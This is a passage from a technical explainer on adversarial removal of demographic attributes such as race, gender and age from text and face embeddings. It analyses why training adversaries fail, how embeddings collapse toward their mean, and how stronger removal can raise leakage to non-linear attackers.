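| Sentiment, race | 67.4%, 64.7% | 64.5%, 56.0% | 1.0 points |
| Mention, race | 81.2%, 81.5% | 71.5%, 63.1% | 3.9 points |
| Mention, gender | 77.5%, 75.6% | 60.1%, 58.5% | 0.5 points |
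| Mention, age | 74.7%, 72.5% | 59.4%, 57.3% | 0.4 points |

(The last column follows from the gaps that Elazar and Goldberg publish. They count an accuracy of 49% as one point from chance, since anyone could reverse the predictions.)

Adversarial training cut the attacker's advantage over chance from 14.5 points to 6.0 for race in the sentiment task, but only from 10.1 points to 8.5 for gender. Yet the gender adversary ended closer to chance than the race adversary did. So the training adversary can fall to 50% accuracy whether training removed most of the attribute or hardly any of it.

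Elazar and Goldberg tested whether overfitting could explain the new attacker's success. The encoder and adversary might have cleaned the training tweets perfectly without learning anything that carried over to other tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of the training data and tested them on the remaining 10%. These attackers would have had 50% accuracy if the cleaning had been perfect, but they reached between 58.1% (gender) and 64.3% (race in the mention task).

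Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) raise a more serious objection in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the attacker for the mention task generalised poorly, both to new tweets of the same kind and to other domains, and concluded that it relied on correlations peculiar to the original sample. The mention figures are therefore weaker evidence that the network would reveal the race, gender or age of new people. The sentiment result is stronger evidence, because the attack there worked better on unseen tweets. The objection also doesn't explain why the attacker succeeded where the adversary failed, since the adversary trained on the same sample and could have used the same correlations.

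The training adversary probably missed some information carried by rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained ten attackers. At least nine of the ten agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of these, or 82%. So even when average accuracy is 56%, an attacker can classify a minority of people fairly reliably. The tweets that attackers classified consistently contained significantly rarer words than the tweets on which they split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words receive too few updates during training for the encoder to lose their association with one group. This could happen even if the attribute did not move around in the representation.

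### Stronger adversaries

The obvious response is to make the adversary harder to beat. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights. Some of the resulting leakage figures, with the attacker's hidden layer kept at 300 units:

| Setting | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
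|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| 5,000 units | 56.2% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| λ = 5 | task fails | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Two adversaries | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

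No setting reached 50%, and no remedy worked best for all three attributes. Larger adversaries helped with gender but never with race, and age leaked slightly more with an adversary of 5,000 or 8,000 units than with no removal. Each setting has only one figure, so differences of a point or two may be luck.

A larger λ does not make the adversary better at finding the attribute. In the sentiment task at λ = 3, the adversary's accuracy was within 0.1 points of chance, while the attacker's reached 60.2%, higher than at λ = 1. At λ = 5, sentiment accuracy fell to 50.0%. Above 5, training became so unstable that accuracy on the main task never rose above chance.

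Using several adversaries addresses the problem in the two-coordinate example more directly. If one adversary has the weights $(2, 0)$ and another has $(0, 2)$, moving the attribute from one coordinate to the other no longer helps the encoder. Five adversaries gave the lowest race and gender leakage in the table. But Elazar and Goldberg add the adversaries' losses together, so five can push the encoder about five times as hard as one, with much the same side effects as a large λ. With five adversaries, main-task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the model could not learn the task. On the skewed sentiment data, race leakage was 60.6% with one adversary, 70.8% with two, 67.9% with three and 58.6% with five, which doesn't look like a steady benefit.

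They also tried resetting the adversary's weights every few passes, starting its training before the encoder's, adding hidden layers, and randomly switching off parts of the embedding during training. None of these improved on the other methods. A reset adversary starts from scratch, but unlike an attacker, it has to learn while the encoder is still changing.

Different starting weights don't ensure that adversaries end up using different features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, add a penalty that forces them apart. If the matrix $G_i$ holds the hidden features that adversary $i$ computes for a batch of tweets, the penalty is

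$$\lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\lVert G_i^{\top} G_j \right\rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero when every feature of one adversary is at right angles to every feature of the others. It is also zero when all the features shrink to nothing, so too large a penalty produces weak adversaries instead of diverse ones.

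Han and colleagues kept the emoji-trained DeepMoji encoder fixed and trained two further layers on its output to classify sentiment. Race and sentiment were strongly correlated in their training data but not in their test data. Without removal, the true positive rates of the two racial groups differed by 31.8 percentage points. One adversary reduced this gap to 13.0, three ordinary adversaries to 12.0 and three diverse ones to 8.4, on average over ten runs. Task accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5% with the diverse adversaries, probably because race was a misleading cue on the balanced test data.

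Training against the diverse adversaries barely changed how much the embeddings revealed. A linear attacker predicted race from the last hidden layer with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without removal. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested provides meaningful privacy, and attribute this partly to the fixed encoder. The encoder can't be the whole reason, because the trainable layers were free to discard the information. INLP, which repeatedly deletes the direction that a linear classifier uses, lowered the attacker's accuracy to 66.6%. The diverse adversaries were a real improvement for someone who only wants fairer decisions from this classifier, but they did almost nothing to make the embeddings safer to publish.

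Later results with groups of adversaries are also mixed. PASS, one of the face methods that Öztürk and colleagues ran for comparison, retrains its adversaries one at a time so that the others keep penalising directions the encoder has already used. Its lowest gender leakage was 91.0%. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports exploratory tests on chest X-rays, scoring how well demographic information can be recovered, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.961 without removal and between 0.521 and 0.771 for three configurations with groups of adversaries. The strongest configuration met the removal criterion on the test data but missed it on the development data. Instability is another recurring complaint. *BLIND* (2022), which develops a way of reducing bias without demographic labels, describes an early attempt at adversarial training as "highly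 unstable and impractical".

### When the adversary receives a noisy copy

The attacker and the adversary may also receive different inputs. This happened in the first section's variant of TEMPER (Öztürk and colleagues' method), where the adversary's predictions of gender stayed close to chance but a new attacker's did not.

The encoder in this variant turns each face embedding into a mean vector $\mu$ of 480 numbers and a noise level for each number. During training, it draws a noisy sample

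$$u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ cannot go below 0.135. The removal loss rewards the encoder when the adversary is uncertain about $u$. The system, however, stores $\mu$ without the noise, rescaled to length 1.

The encoder can then lower its loss by shrinking $\mu$ until it is small compared with the noise. Suppose $\mu$ is a single number, +0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, and $\sigma$ is at its minimum. The best guess of the group from the noisy sample is right 99.99% of the time. Shrinking the means to ±0.05 reduces this to 64.4%, and shrinking them to ±0.005 reduces it to 51.5%. But the stored template is +1 for one group and −1 for the other in all three cases, because rescaling to length 1 undoes the shrinking. Öztürk and colleagues prove more generally that scaling $\mu$ down can make the information in the sample arbitrarily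 small while leaving the template unchanged.

Their measurements separate this effect from the ordinary gap. All figures are balanced accuracies for gender:

| λ | Adversary, noisy sample | New attacker, noisy sample | New attacker, stored template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.5% | 75.6% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 50.9% | 62.2% |

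At λ = 10, the new attacker beats the adversary by 24 points on the same noisy input, and removing the noise adds another 9. The noise matters far more at λ = 1,000, where the attacker gains only 3 points on the noisy input and another 15 from the clean template. At that setting, the typical spread of a coordinate of $\mu$ has shrunk to about 0.03, well below the noise.

The comparison is less clean than Elazar and Goldberg's, because the adversary was a modest network that took one update for each encoder update. It also had a handicap in its training data. It learned from the noise-free means, but without rescaling their coordinates, and at λ = 1,000 the means shared an offset 12.4 times as large as the differences between people. (Strong removal often squeezes embeddings together like this, as the next section explains.)

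An adversary should train on the same vector that the system will store. Öztürk and colleagues did this in a simpler model, which also uses a linear map to reduce each template to 42 numbers. At λ = 30, its adversary predicted gender with 55.4% accuracy on the training data, while the strongest attacker reached 51.2% on new people. The two accuracies are not strictly comparable because they were measured on different people, but the adversary does not always look weaker than the attacker.

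### Training on earlier embeddings

Even with the right input, an adversary that learns only from the latest embeddings can forget how to detect earlier encodings of the attribute. In the two-coordinate example, once the attribute has moved to the second coordinate, the current data no longer trains the adversary to use the first, and the encoder may later move the attribute back. The full version of TEMPER therefore keeps a *memory* of the templates and attribute labels from the 256 most recent batches. At each update, the adversary trains on the current batch and one stored batch chosen at random.

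If the adversary in the two-coordinate case trained on examples from both before and after the move, it would learn weights such as $(2, 2)$. It would then detect the attribute in either coordinate, so the encoder would gain nothing by moving the attribute back. Storing templates has much the same effect as adding adversaries, but doesn't require training several networks. Öztürk and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on adversarial image generation, which used a history of generated images for the same purpose.

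The memory covers only recent batches, however. Each batch contains 256 images, so 256 batches hold about 65,000 templates, or roughly 2% of one pass through the training images. The adversary can still forget anything older. Old examples can also make it worse at classifying current ones. Suppose the encoder swaps the groups, so that group 1 moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ and group 0 moves the other way. The stored and current examples now have opposite labels at the same positions, so an adversary trained equally on both can do no better than chance, even though the current embeddings separate the groups completely.

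In the experiments, the memory did little to reduce leakage. When Öztürk and colleagues added it to a version of TEMPER that already had a term for keeping templates of the same person similar, gender leakage and the true match rate both changed by less than 3 points. For ethnicity, the true match rate rose from 83.9% to 87.6%, but leakage also rose, from 27.2% to 28.8%. Without the similarity term, the memory lowered the true match rate for gender from 70.9% to 49.6% and left leakage almost the same. These results don't support the idea that forgetting was the main source of leakage in this system, but they don't rule out that the attribute moves during training, because the memory may be too short. Öztürk and colleagues kept the memory in the final method only because they had fixed that choice before running the comparisons.

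## Why does strong removal pull embeddings toward their mean?

An encoder can lower its removal loss by moving the attribute to a direction that the adversary does not use, or by making all embeddings alike. In the state called *collapse*, nearly all inputs receive nearly the same embedding, which makes both groups and individual people hard to tell apart.

### The constant embedding

Suppose the encoder gives every input the same vector $c$. With two groups of equal size, the adversary can do no better than assign each group a probability of 1/2, so its loss and entropy are both log 2, the highest values any encoder can force on an ideal adversary. Measures that compare the groups directly also reach their minimum. The groups' moments all match, the maximum mean discrepancy is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 because the kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings, and distance covariance is zero because all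 distances are zero.

Every removal term therefore pushes embeddings toward a constant, and only the utility terms counteract this. Öztürk and colleagues write that giving everyone the same template trivially minimises their privacy loss, because that template reveals neither the attribute nor the identity.

The task loss can oppose collapse only up to a point, because a constant embedding has a loss of just log 2, or 0.693, on a balanced two-class task, while the removal weight λ has no upper limit. For example, Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment encoder had a task accuracy of 67.4%, and an adversary could predict race from its embeddings with 64.5% accuracy. If all predictions are equally confident, those accuracies correspond to losses of 0.631 for the task and 0.650 for the adversary. Replacing the embedding with a constant then adds 0.062 to the task loss but improves the removal term by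 0.043λ, so it lowers the encoder's total loss once λ exceeds about 1.45. This compares only the original embedding with a constant one, and a good encoder would find something in between. Still, it makes it less surprising that sentiment accuracy in those experiments fell to chance at λ = 5.

A task loss doesn't favour any particular constant. Many systems, however, also try to keep each new embedding close to the original one, $x$. If they measure closeness by squared distance, the best constant is the mean $m = \mathbb{E}[x]$, because

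$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - c\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - m\rVert^2 + \lVert m - c\rVert^2.$$

Writing $x - c$ as $(x - m) + (m - c)$, where $m$ is the mean of $x$, and squaring gives $\|x - m\|^2$, $\|m - c\|^2$ and a cross term that averages to zero. The first term does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero only at $c = m$, so the mean is the constant with the lowest average squared error. A decoder that has to reconstruct $x$ from an embedding with no information in it must produce the same output for everyone, so its best output is also the mean.

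### A model of uniform shrinkage

A simple model shows how an encoder can approach this solution gradually. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose that the encoder can only pull every embedding toward the mean by the same factor:

$$r = m + t\,(x - m).$$

At $t = 1$ the embeddings are unchanged, and at $t = 0$ they are all equal to $m$. Let $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - m\rVert^2$ be the total variance of the original embeddings and $D$ the squared distance between the two group means. Shrinking moves each embedding by $(1 - t)$ times its distance from $m$, which gives a retention cost of $(1-t)^2 V$. It also multiplies the distance between the group means by $t$. If the removal term is the squared distance between those means, the encoder minimises

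$$(1 - t)^2\, V + \lambda\, t^2 D,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t = \frac{V}{V + \lambda D}.$$

For face embeddings of length 1, $V$ is close to 1. The squared length of an embedding is on average $V + \lVert m \rVert^2$, and $\lVert m \rVert^2$ is roughly the average similarity between two different people, which Öztürk and colleagues measured as 0.003. (Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.) With $V = 1$ and an assumed $D = 0.04$, the model gives the following values:

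| λ | t | Squared distance between group means | Retention cost | Typical similarity of two different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.000024 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00000025 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The last column is approximately $\lVert m\rVert^2 / (\lVert m\rVert^2 + t^2 V)$. It approaches 1 because the shared vector $m$ makes up a larger share of every embedding as the differences between people shrink.

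Judged by the third column, removal works very well. At λ = 1,000 the squared distance between the groups is about 1,700 times smaller than it was. Yet the attribute is as easy to predict as before. For every $t$ above zero, anyone can undo the shrinkage with

$$x = m + \frac{r - m}{t}.$$

An attacker doesn't need to know $m$ or $t$, because standardising each coordinate (subtracting its average and dividing by its spread) gives the same result for the shrunken embeddings as for the original ones. So the embedding keeps all its information about the attribute for every positive $t$, and at $t = 0$ it loses that information along with everything else.

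With these squared costs, $t$ never quite reaches zero, but with other costs it can. If the removal term is the distance between the group means rather than its square, the best value is $t = 1 - \lambda\sqrt{D}/(2V)$, which reaches zero at λ = 10 in this example. If the retention cost is also an unsquared distance, the objective is linear in $t$, so the best value stays at $t = 1$ until λ passes about 5, then jumps to $t = 0$.

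### Why an adversary can reward shrinkage

Shrinking the embeddings lowers the squared distance between means because that distance depends on scale. The loss of an ideal adversary, however, depends only on how much information the embedding carries about the attribute, which shrinking doesn't change. Its loss would be the same for every $t$ above zero and would jump to log 2 at $t = 0$. With a large enough λ, a constant embedding could still have the lowest total loss, but the gradient of the removal term would not push the encoder to shrink the embeddings toward it.

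Real adversaries are limited, for example in how large their weights can be. Suppose everyone in one group has the embedding $t$, everyone in the other has $-t$, and the adversary is a logistic regression whose weight cannot exceed 2. At $t = 1$ it assigns each person's true group a probability of 0.881. At $t = 0.1$ the probability is 0.550, and at $t = 0.01$ it is 0.505, for a loss of 0.683, close to the 0.693 it would get by guessing. A threshold at zero would still identify every person's group correctly.

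Few adversaries have an explicit limit on their weights, but slow learning has a similar effect. To get back to 0.881 at $t = 0.01$, the adversary needs a weight of 200. The gradient for that weight is proportional to $t$, so shrinking the embeddings slows the adversary's recovery as well as raising its loss. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, raising the weight from 2 to 200 takes more than 400,000 updates, even if the encoder doesn't change. Optimisers that adapt the step size, such as Adam, are much faster.

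When the groups are perfectly separable, as in this example, a larger weight always lowers the adversary's loss. No finite weight is therefore optimal, and the encoder can always improve its reversed loss by shrinking the embeddings further. Gender is nearly perfectly separable in unprotected face embeddings.

The entropy objective has a further problem, even if the adversary is ideal before each step. Öztürk and colleagues point out that the gradient of the entropy, computed with the classifier held fixed, generally differs from the gradient of the true information. For example, suppose that 80% of group 1 has the embedding +1 and the rest −1, with the proportions reversed in group 0. The ideal adversary gives the likelier group a probability of 0.8, so its cross-entropy and its entropy are both 0.500. Now shrink all embeddings by 10% before the adversary adapts. The cross-entropy rises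 only to 0.502, but the entropy rises to 0.531. With smaller steps, the increase in cross-entropy becomes negligible compared with the increase in entropy.

After the adversary has adapted, both numbers return to 0.500, and the encoder gains just as much by shrinking the embeddings again. Rewarding the encoder for the adversary's uncertainty instead of its errors prevents overshooting, as the two-weight model showed earlier, but it also steadily pulls the embeddings toward their mean. This is why Öztürk and colleagues standardise the templates before passing them to their training classifier.

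### Deleting only what reveals the attribute

Uniform shrinkage is a poor way to remove an attribute, even in the model above. A better map would delete only the coordinate along the line between the two group means. Its loss would be the variance along that line. With groups of equal size, the distance between the means contributes $D/4 = 0.01$ to this variance, and the remaining variance of 0.99 adds about 0.002 if it is spread evenly over 512 coordinates. The total loss is then about 0.012, and the distance between the group means is exactly zero. Uniform shrinkage at λ = 100 has a total loss of 0.80 and leaves the means apart.

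Trained encoders are not restricted to uniform shrinkage, so they could in principle find such a map. One obstacle is that the attribute rarely lies along a single line. In unprotected face embeddings, non-linear attackers predict gender far better than linear ones, so equalizing the group means would leave most of the leakage in place. A map that removes the rest has to change many directions in a coordinated way, and the encoder can find it only by following the gradients of an adversary that is still learning. Shrinking needs no such coordination because it weakens every pattern that a scale-sensitive adversary might use, including those nobody has located.

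The starting point, $t = 1$, also favours shrinkage. The retention term $(1 - t)^2 V$ has its minimum there, so it is flat, while the removal term is not. For any positive λ, the first small steps inward therefore reduce the removal term while barely raising the retention term, which grows noticeably only once the embeddings have moved further. With a large λ, the encoder can lose most of the differences between people before the adversary has learned anything precise about the attribute.

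Even a map that removed only gender information would lower verification accuracy somewhat, because gender helps distinguish people, but much less than collapse does.

### Collapse in face templates

Öztürk and colleagues measured the similarity between two templates of the same person and between templates of two different people. With no removal, the average similarity is 0.744 for the same person and 0.003 for different people. They define representation collapse as occurring when the two distributions of similarities coincide near 1, and they found it in two of the methods they tested at the strongest setting.

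One of these methods is DVPF (short for deep variational privacy funnel). Its encoder turns a face embedding into a random vector of 128 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs a 512-number embedding from that vector. The reconstruction is the template. A weight α sets the strength of removal. Öztürk and colleagues ran two versions because the published description and the public code differ. For gender, the version that follows the code gave these results:

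| α | Similarity, same person | Similarity, different people | Equal error rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.744 | 0.003 | 1.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.829 | 0.387 | 2.8% | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.467 | 5.4% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.630 | 13.4% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 0.851 | 0.720 | 20.3% | 56.0% |
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.839 | 31.1% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 48.6% | 50.5% |

The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine pairs the system rejects equals the share of false pairs it accepts. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%. The true match rate falls even faster, to 32.7% at α = 5, 8.2% at α = 10 and less than 0.1% at α = 100.

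The collapse is gradual here, and leakage falls along with the ability to recognise people. At α = 100 the decoder gives nearly everyone the same output, as expected when its input carries almost no information, so the 50.5% leakage at that point is not evidence of selective removal. The removal term may not be the only cause of the collapse. In this method α also multiplies a compression term, which is meant to limit what the random vector reveals about the input in general, so these experiments can't show how much of the collapse comes from hiding gender.

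Training for longer can have much the same effect as a larger weight. When Öztürk and colleagues trained the code version for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, the true match rate at α = 5 dropped from 32.7% to 6.5%, and leakage dropped from 56.0% to 52.1%. But in the version that follows the paper, longer training at α = 10 raised the true match rate from 51.5% to 76.1% and leakage from 80.1% to 91.0%. So a strong removal term doesn't always keep pulling the embeddings together, and the effect of longer training can depend on details of the implementation.

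PFRNet, which matches the moments of the two groups, collapsed abruptly as λ increased. At λ = 1, its equal error rate for the gender model was 3.7% and its leakage was 92.9%. At λ = 3, both average similarities rounded to 1.000, the equal error rate was 50.2% and the leakage was 53.5%. At λ = 10, the leakage was 50.0% and the true match rate was below 0.1%. No intermediate setting gave useful protection. For ethnicity, where the penalty adds up the differences between all six pairs of groups, the true match rate had already fallen below 1% at λ = 0.3.

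PFRNet uses unsquared distances for both its reconstruction loss and its moment penalty, so the jump resembles the straight-line case of the shrinkage model. The resemblance may be partly accidental. PFRNet's reconstruction loss compares the original embeddings with the output of a decoder, not with the templates themselves. The decoder takes the template and a separate attribute part as input and can amplify values that the encoder has shrunk, so the term that should oppose collapse is weaker than in the shrinkage model.

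### Near collapse

Templates can still be used to tell people apart when those of different people are very similar. Even without a removal term (λ = 0), PFRNet gives different people an average similarity of 0.877, because its templates share a large common component, but its equal error rate is only 3.6%.

The shrinkage model explains why. Write $\delta$ and $\delta'$ for two embeddings' original differences from the mean, keeping only the parts at right angles to $m$. When $t$ is small, the similarity of the shrunken embeddings is approximately

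$$1 - \frac{t^2}{2\lVert m\rVert^2}\,\lVert \delta - \delta' \rVert^2.$$

The factor in front is the same for every pair, so shrinking the embeddings further pushes all similarities closer to 1 but hardly changes their order. A verifier with a suitably high threshold can still recognise people, and the attacker is affected about as little by uniform shrinkage.

One of Öztürk and colleagues' own models, the variant of TEMPER whose adversary received noisy copies of the templates, is close to this state at λ = 1,000. Templates of the same person have an average similarity of 0.999, and templates of different people 0.998. The similarities vary so little that the two distributions stay apart, and the equal error rate is 10.4%, even though someone looking only at the averages would probably conclude that the templates are useless. An attacker that standardises its inputs also still predicted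 gender with 70.4% accuracy on the people in IJB-C, although a classifier without standardisation can miss it completely.

This is *near collapse*, where the differences between people are tiny compared with what all templates share, but still carry information. In *full collapse*, as with PFRNet at λ = 10, the differences are gone or useless. A removal loss can look almost the same in both states, even though fully collapsed templates leak little and are useless, while nearly collapsed ones may still leak the protected attribute.

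Rounding can hide small differences between templates. Suppose two people's templates each differ from the shared vector by one part in 10,000, in perpendicular directions. Their similarity is about 0.99999999, which the usual 32-bit format rounds to exactly 1 because it can only represent steps of about 0.00000006 near 1. A system that computes similarities in this format would treat the two people as identical, but an attacker who reads the coordinates directly could still detect the difference. A true match rate near zero therefore doesn't prove that the attribute is gone.

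### Collapse in an encoder trained from images

The face methods above transform finished embeddings. Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *TraceDiffusion* while training an encoder on photographs. They wanted to generate synthetic faces that keep a real person's visible attributes but not their identity. They therefore needed an embedding that identifies people while revealing as little as possible about 40 attributes, such as hair colour and age. They trained the encoder on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of 10,177 people.

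The gradient reversal layer has been compared with a penalty called CLUB, which estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between embeddings and attributes. CLUB trains a network to predict attributes from embeddings, then measures how much better its predictions fit a person's own attributes than other people's. A constant embedding makes this difference zero, so it is a trivial solution for CLUB, as it is for the other removal terms.

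Dombrowski and colleagues measured leakage by training a linear classifier for each attribute and averaging the classifiers' areas under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random person with the attribute than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. Identity retrieval is the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour among the embeddings shows the same person.

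| Size of embedding | Removal | Attribute AUC, new people | Retrieval, training people | Retrieval, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | 0.890 | 0.771 | 0.808 |
| 512 | Gradient reversal | 0.640 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| 512 | CLUB | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.784 |
| 32 | None | 0.815 | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| 32 | CLUB | 0.640 | 0.733 | 0.718 |

Gradient reversal lowered the AUC from 0.890 to 0.640 but destroyed the encoder's ability to identify people. CLUB with 32 numbers reached the same AUC and kept retrieval at 0.718, so an AUC of 0.640 does not require nearly as much loss of identity as gradient reversal caused. Some loss is inevitable because the 40 attributes together help identify a person. Using the attributes alone, the right person can be found 20.5% of the time.

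Dombrowski and colleagues overstate the result for this model when they conclude that gradient reversal forces the encoder toward "a constant embedding". A constant embedding would give an AUC of 0.5 for predicting the attributes, and this model's AUC was 0.640. The encoder lost nearly all identity information but kept a fair amount about the attributes. In a related experiment that used compressed versions of the photographs as input, the embedding did end up close to constant. With no removal, the AUC was 0.819 and retrieval for new people was 0.567. A removal weight of 5 lowered retrieval to 0.043 but the AUC only to 0.741. At a weight of 20, retrieval was 0.002 and the AUC was 0.504. Removal is meant to take out the attributes and keep identity, but here identity was lost first. With embeddings of 16 numbers, a weight of 5 even left the attributes easier to predict than no removal did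 (AUC 0.775 against 0.728), while retrieval fell from 0.237 to 0.023.

The comparison between gradient reversal and CLUB is not entirely fair. Dombrowski and colleagues raised the CLUB weight gradually over the first ten passes through the data, so that the encoder could learn to identify people first, but they describe no such warm-up for gradient reversal. Part of the drop in AUC also came from the smaller embedding, since shrinking it from 512 numbers to 32 lowered the AUC to 0.815 without any removal term. All the attackers were linear, and non-linear ones might recover more from the CLUB embeddings.

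Embeddings can collapse under CLUB too. With five times the weight and five steps (apparently estimator updates per encoder update), the 32-number version's retrieval fell to 0.007 for people in the training set and 0.076 for new people. The AUC was 0.649, slightly worse than the 0.640 under the milder setting.

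## How can stronger removal help a non-linear attacker?

An attacker can still predict an attribute about as well as before from an embedding that has lost most of the differences between people. In some experiments, removal training even makes the attribute easier to predict. The clearest case comes from Öztürk and colleagues, who changed the parts of TEMPER one at a time to see what each contributed.

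### A map that leaks more after removal training

One of their models is a linear map that turns the 512 numbers of a face embedding into 42, followed by rescaling to length 1. The map trains together with a decoder, which has to reconstruct the original embedding, and against a non-linear adversary. It has neither the term that keeps templates of the same person similar nor the memory of earlier templates. Starting from random weights, this model gave the following results for gender:

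| λ | True match rate | Linear attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 53.3% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 50.2% | 50.3% | 74.0% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| 300 | 2.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |

The linear attacker stays close to chance at every λ. The strongest attacker gains almost 8 points when λ goes from 0 to 3, and it keeps most of that gain at larger values of λ. The strongest attacker is a support vector classifier at λ = 0 and a neural network in the other rows. This switch doesn't explain the rise, because the neural network alone went from 64.5% to 74.0%. The templates also became useless for recognising people.

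Öztürk and colleagues don't explain the rise, but they conclude that the map needs a better starting point. In their final method, it starts from the *principal components* of the embeddings, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. With that start, the same model's leakage instead falls, from 66.6% at λ = 0 to 51.2% at λ = 30, while the true match rate falls from 93.2% to 77.4%.

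They trained each randomly started model with only one seed. When they repeated four settings of the full method with three seeds, leakage varied by at most 0.8 points, but those runs all started from principal components, and random starts may well vary more. It is more reassuring that the rise appears at all three template sizes they tried:

| Size of template | λ = 0 | λ = 3 | λ = 30 | λ = 300 | Random coordinates |
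|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 56.9% | 63.3% | 61.1% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| 42 | 66.3% | 74.0% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| 62 | 74.9% | 82.4% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 83.2% |

The last column gives the leakage when the template is a random selection of coordinates from the original embedding. It is within 3 points of the leakage at λ = 3 for every size, so the removal term did not produce unusually revealing templates. Reconstruction training seems to have lowered the leakage by accident, from 73.3% to 66.3% at size 42, and the removal term seems to have undone this. An operator would still have been better off picking 42 coordinates at random, which gives a true match rate of 90.8% instead of 50.2%.

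Leakage can also rise without any collapse. Öztürk and colleagues trained the full method, with the similarity term and the memory, from both starting points:

| λ | Random start: true match rate, leakage | Principal components: true match rate, leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.3%, 54.6% | 92.1%, 54.5% |
| 10 | 88.7%, 58.8% | 88.2%, 52.5% |
| 30 | 81.9%, 65.8% | 81.0%, 51.7% |

The true match rates are nearly equal in every row, and the leakage is also nearly equal at λ = 3. As λ rises above 3, the leakage increases from one start and decreases from the other. With a random start, the leakage was 58.9% at λ = 0, so weak removal reduced it but strong removal increased it. The linear attacker was within 1 point of chance in all six runs.

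### Two maps of the same embedding

These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality. The maps trained with λ = 0 and λ = 3 both take the original face embedding as input, so neither processes the other's output. An attacker predicts gender from the original embedding with 96.0% accuracy, and does no better from the output of any of the maps.

A map from 512 numbers to 42 has to discard most directions, and training determines which ones it keeps. Gender information is spread across enough directions that this choice affects how much of it remains. With templates of 256 numbers, the full method leaked at least 95.5% at every λ that Öztürk and colleagues tried, so a template half the original size can carry nearly all the gender information an attacker needs. A template of 42 numbers that leaks 66.3% has discarded a lot of that information, and a different set of 42 numbers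 can include some of what was lost.

The inequality therefore allows the rise but doesn't explain why adversarial training would produce the more revealing map. There are at least three possible explanations. The groups might end up with equal means but unequal spreads, training might discard other variation that had been hiding the attribute, or the removal method might add information about the attribute to the embedding. Experiments have demonstrated the third in other systems, but it can't be what happened here, and the first two remain conjectures.

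### Equal means and unequal spreads

Suppose the embedding is a single number $h$, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups. The standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Logistic regression learns only a constant, because the means are equal. A classifier that can use $h^2$ does better. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

$$\log \frac{p_A(h)}{p_B(h)} = \frac{3}{2}h^2 - \log 2,$$

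which is positive when $h^2$ exceeds 0.462, so the best rule is to guess A when $h$ is more than 0.68 away from zero. This is right for 49.7% of group A and 82.6% of group B, or 66.1% on average.

With $n$ independent coordinates of this kind, the log ratios add up, so the best rule is to guess A when the squared length of the embedding exceeds $0.462\,n$. This rule is 73.6% accurate with two coordinates and 93.4% accurate with ten, while logistic regression still learns only a constant.

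Some linear rules beat chance here. Guessing A whenever a single coordinate exceeds 0.68 is right for 24.8% of group A and 91.3% of group B, an average of 58.1%. Linear guardedness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only classifiers trained on a standard loss. Using more coordinates doesn't improve the linear rule, because the spreads are 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B along every direction. A linear threshold can therefore achieve at most 58.1%, even when a rule based on squared length achieves 93.4%.

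He and colleagues make the related point that the AUC can differ from 0.5 even when the groups' means are equal. If everyone in group A has the value 0, while 90% of group B has the value 1 and 10% has the value −9, both means are 0. But a member of group B has the higher value 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.9.

It is easy to construct a case in which a stronger removal term moves an encoder toward unequal spreads. Suppose the original embedding has two independent coordinates, and the encoder can keep only one direction:

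- The first coordinate has mean 0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B, with standard deviation 1 in both.
- The second has mean 0 in both groups, with standard deviation 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

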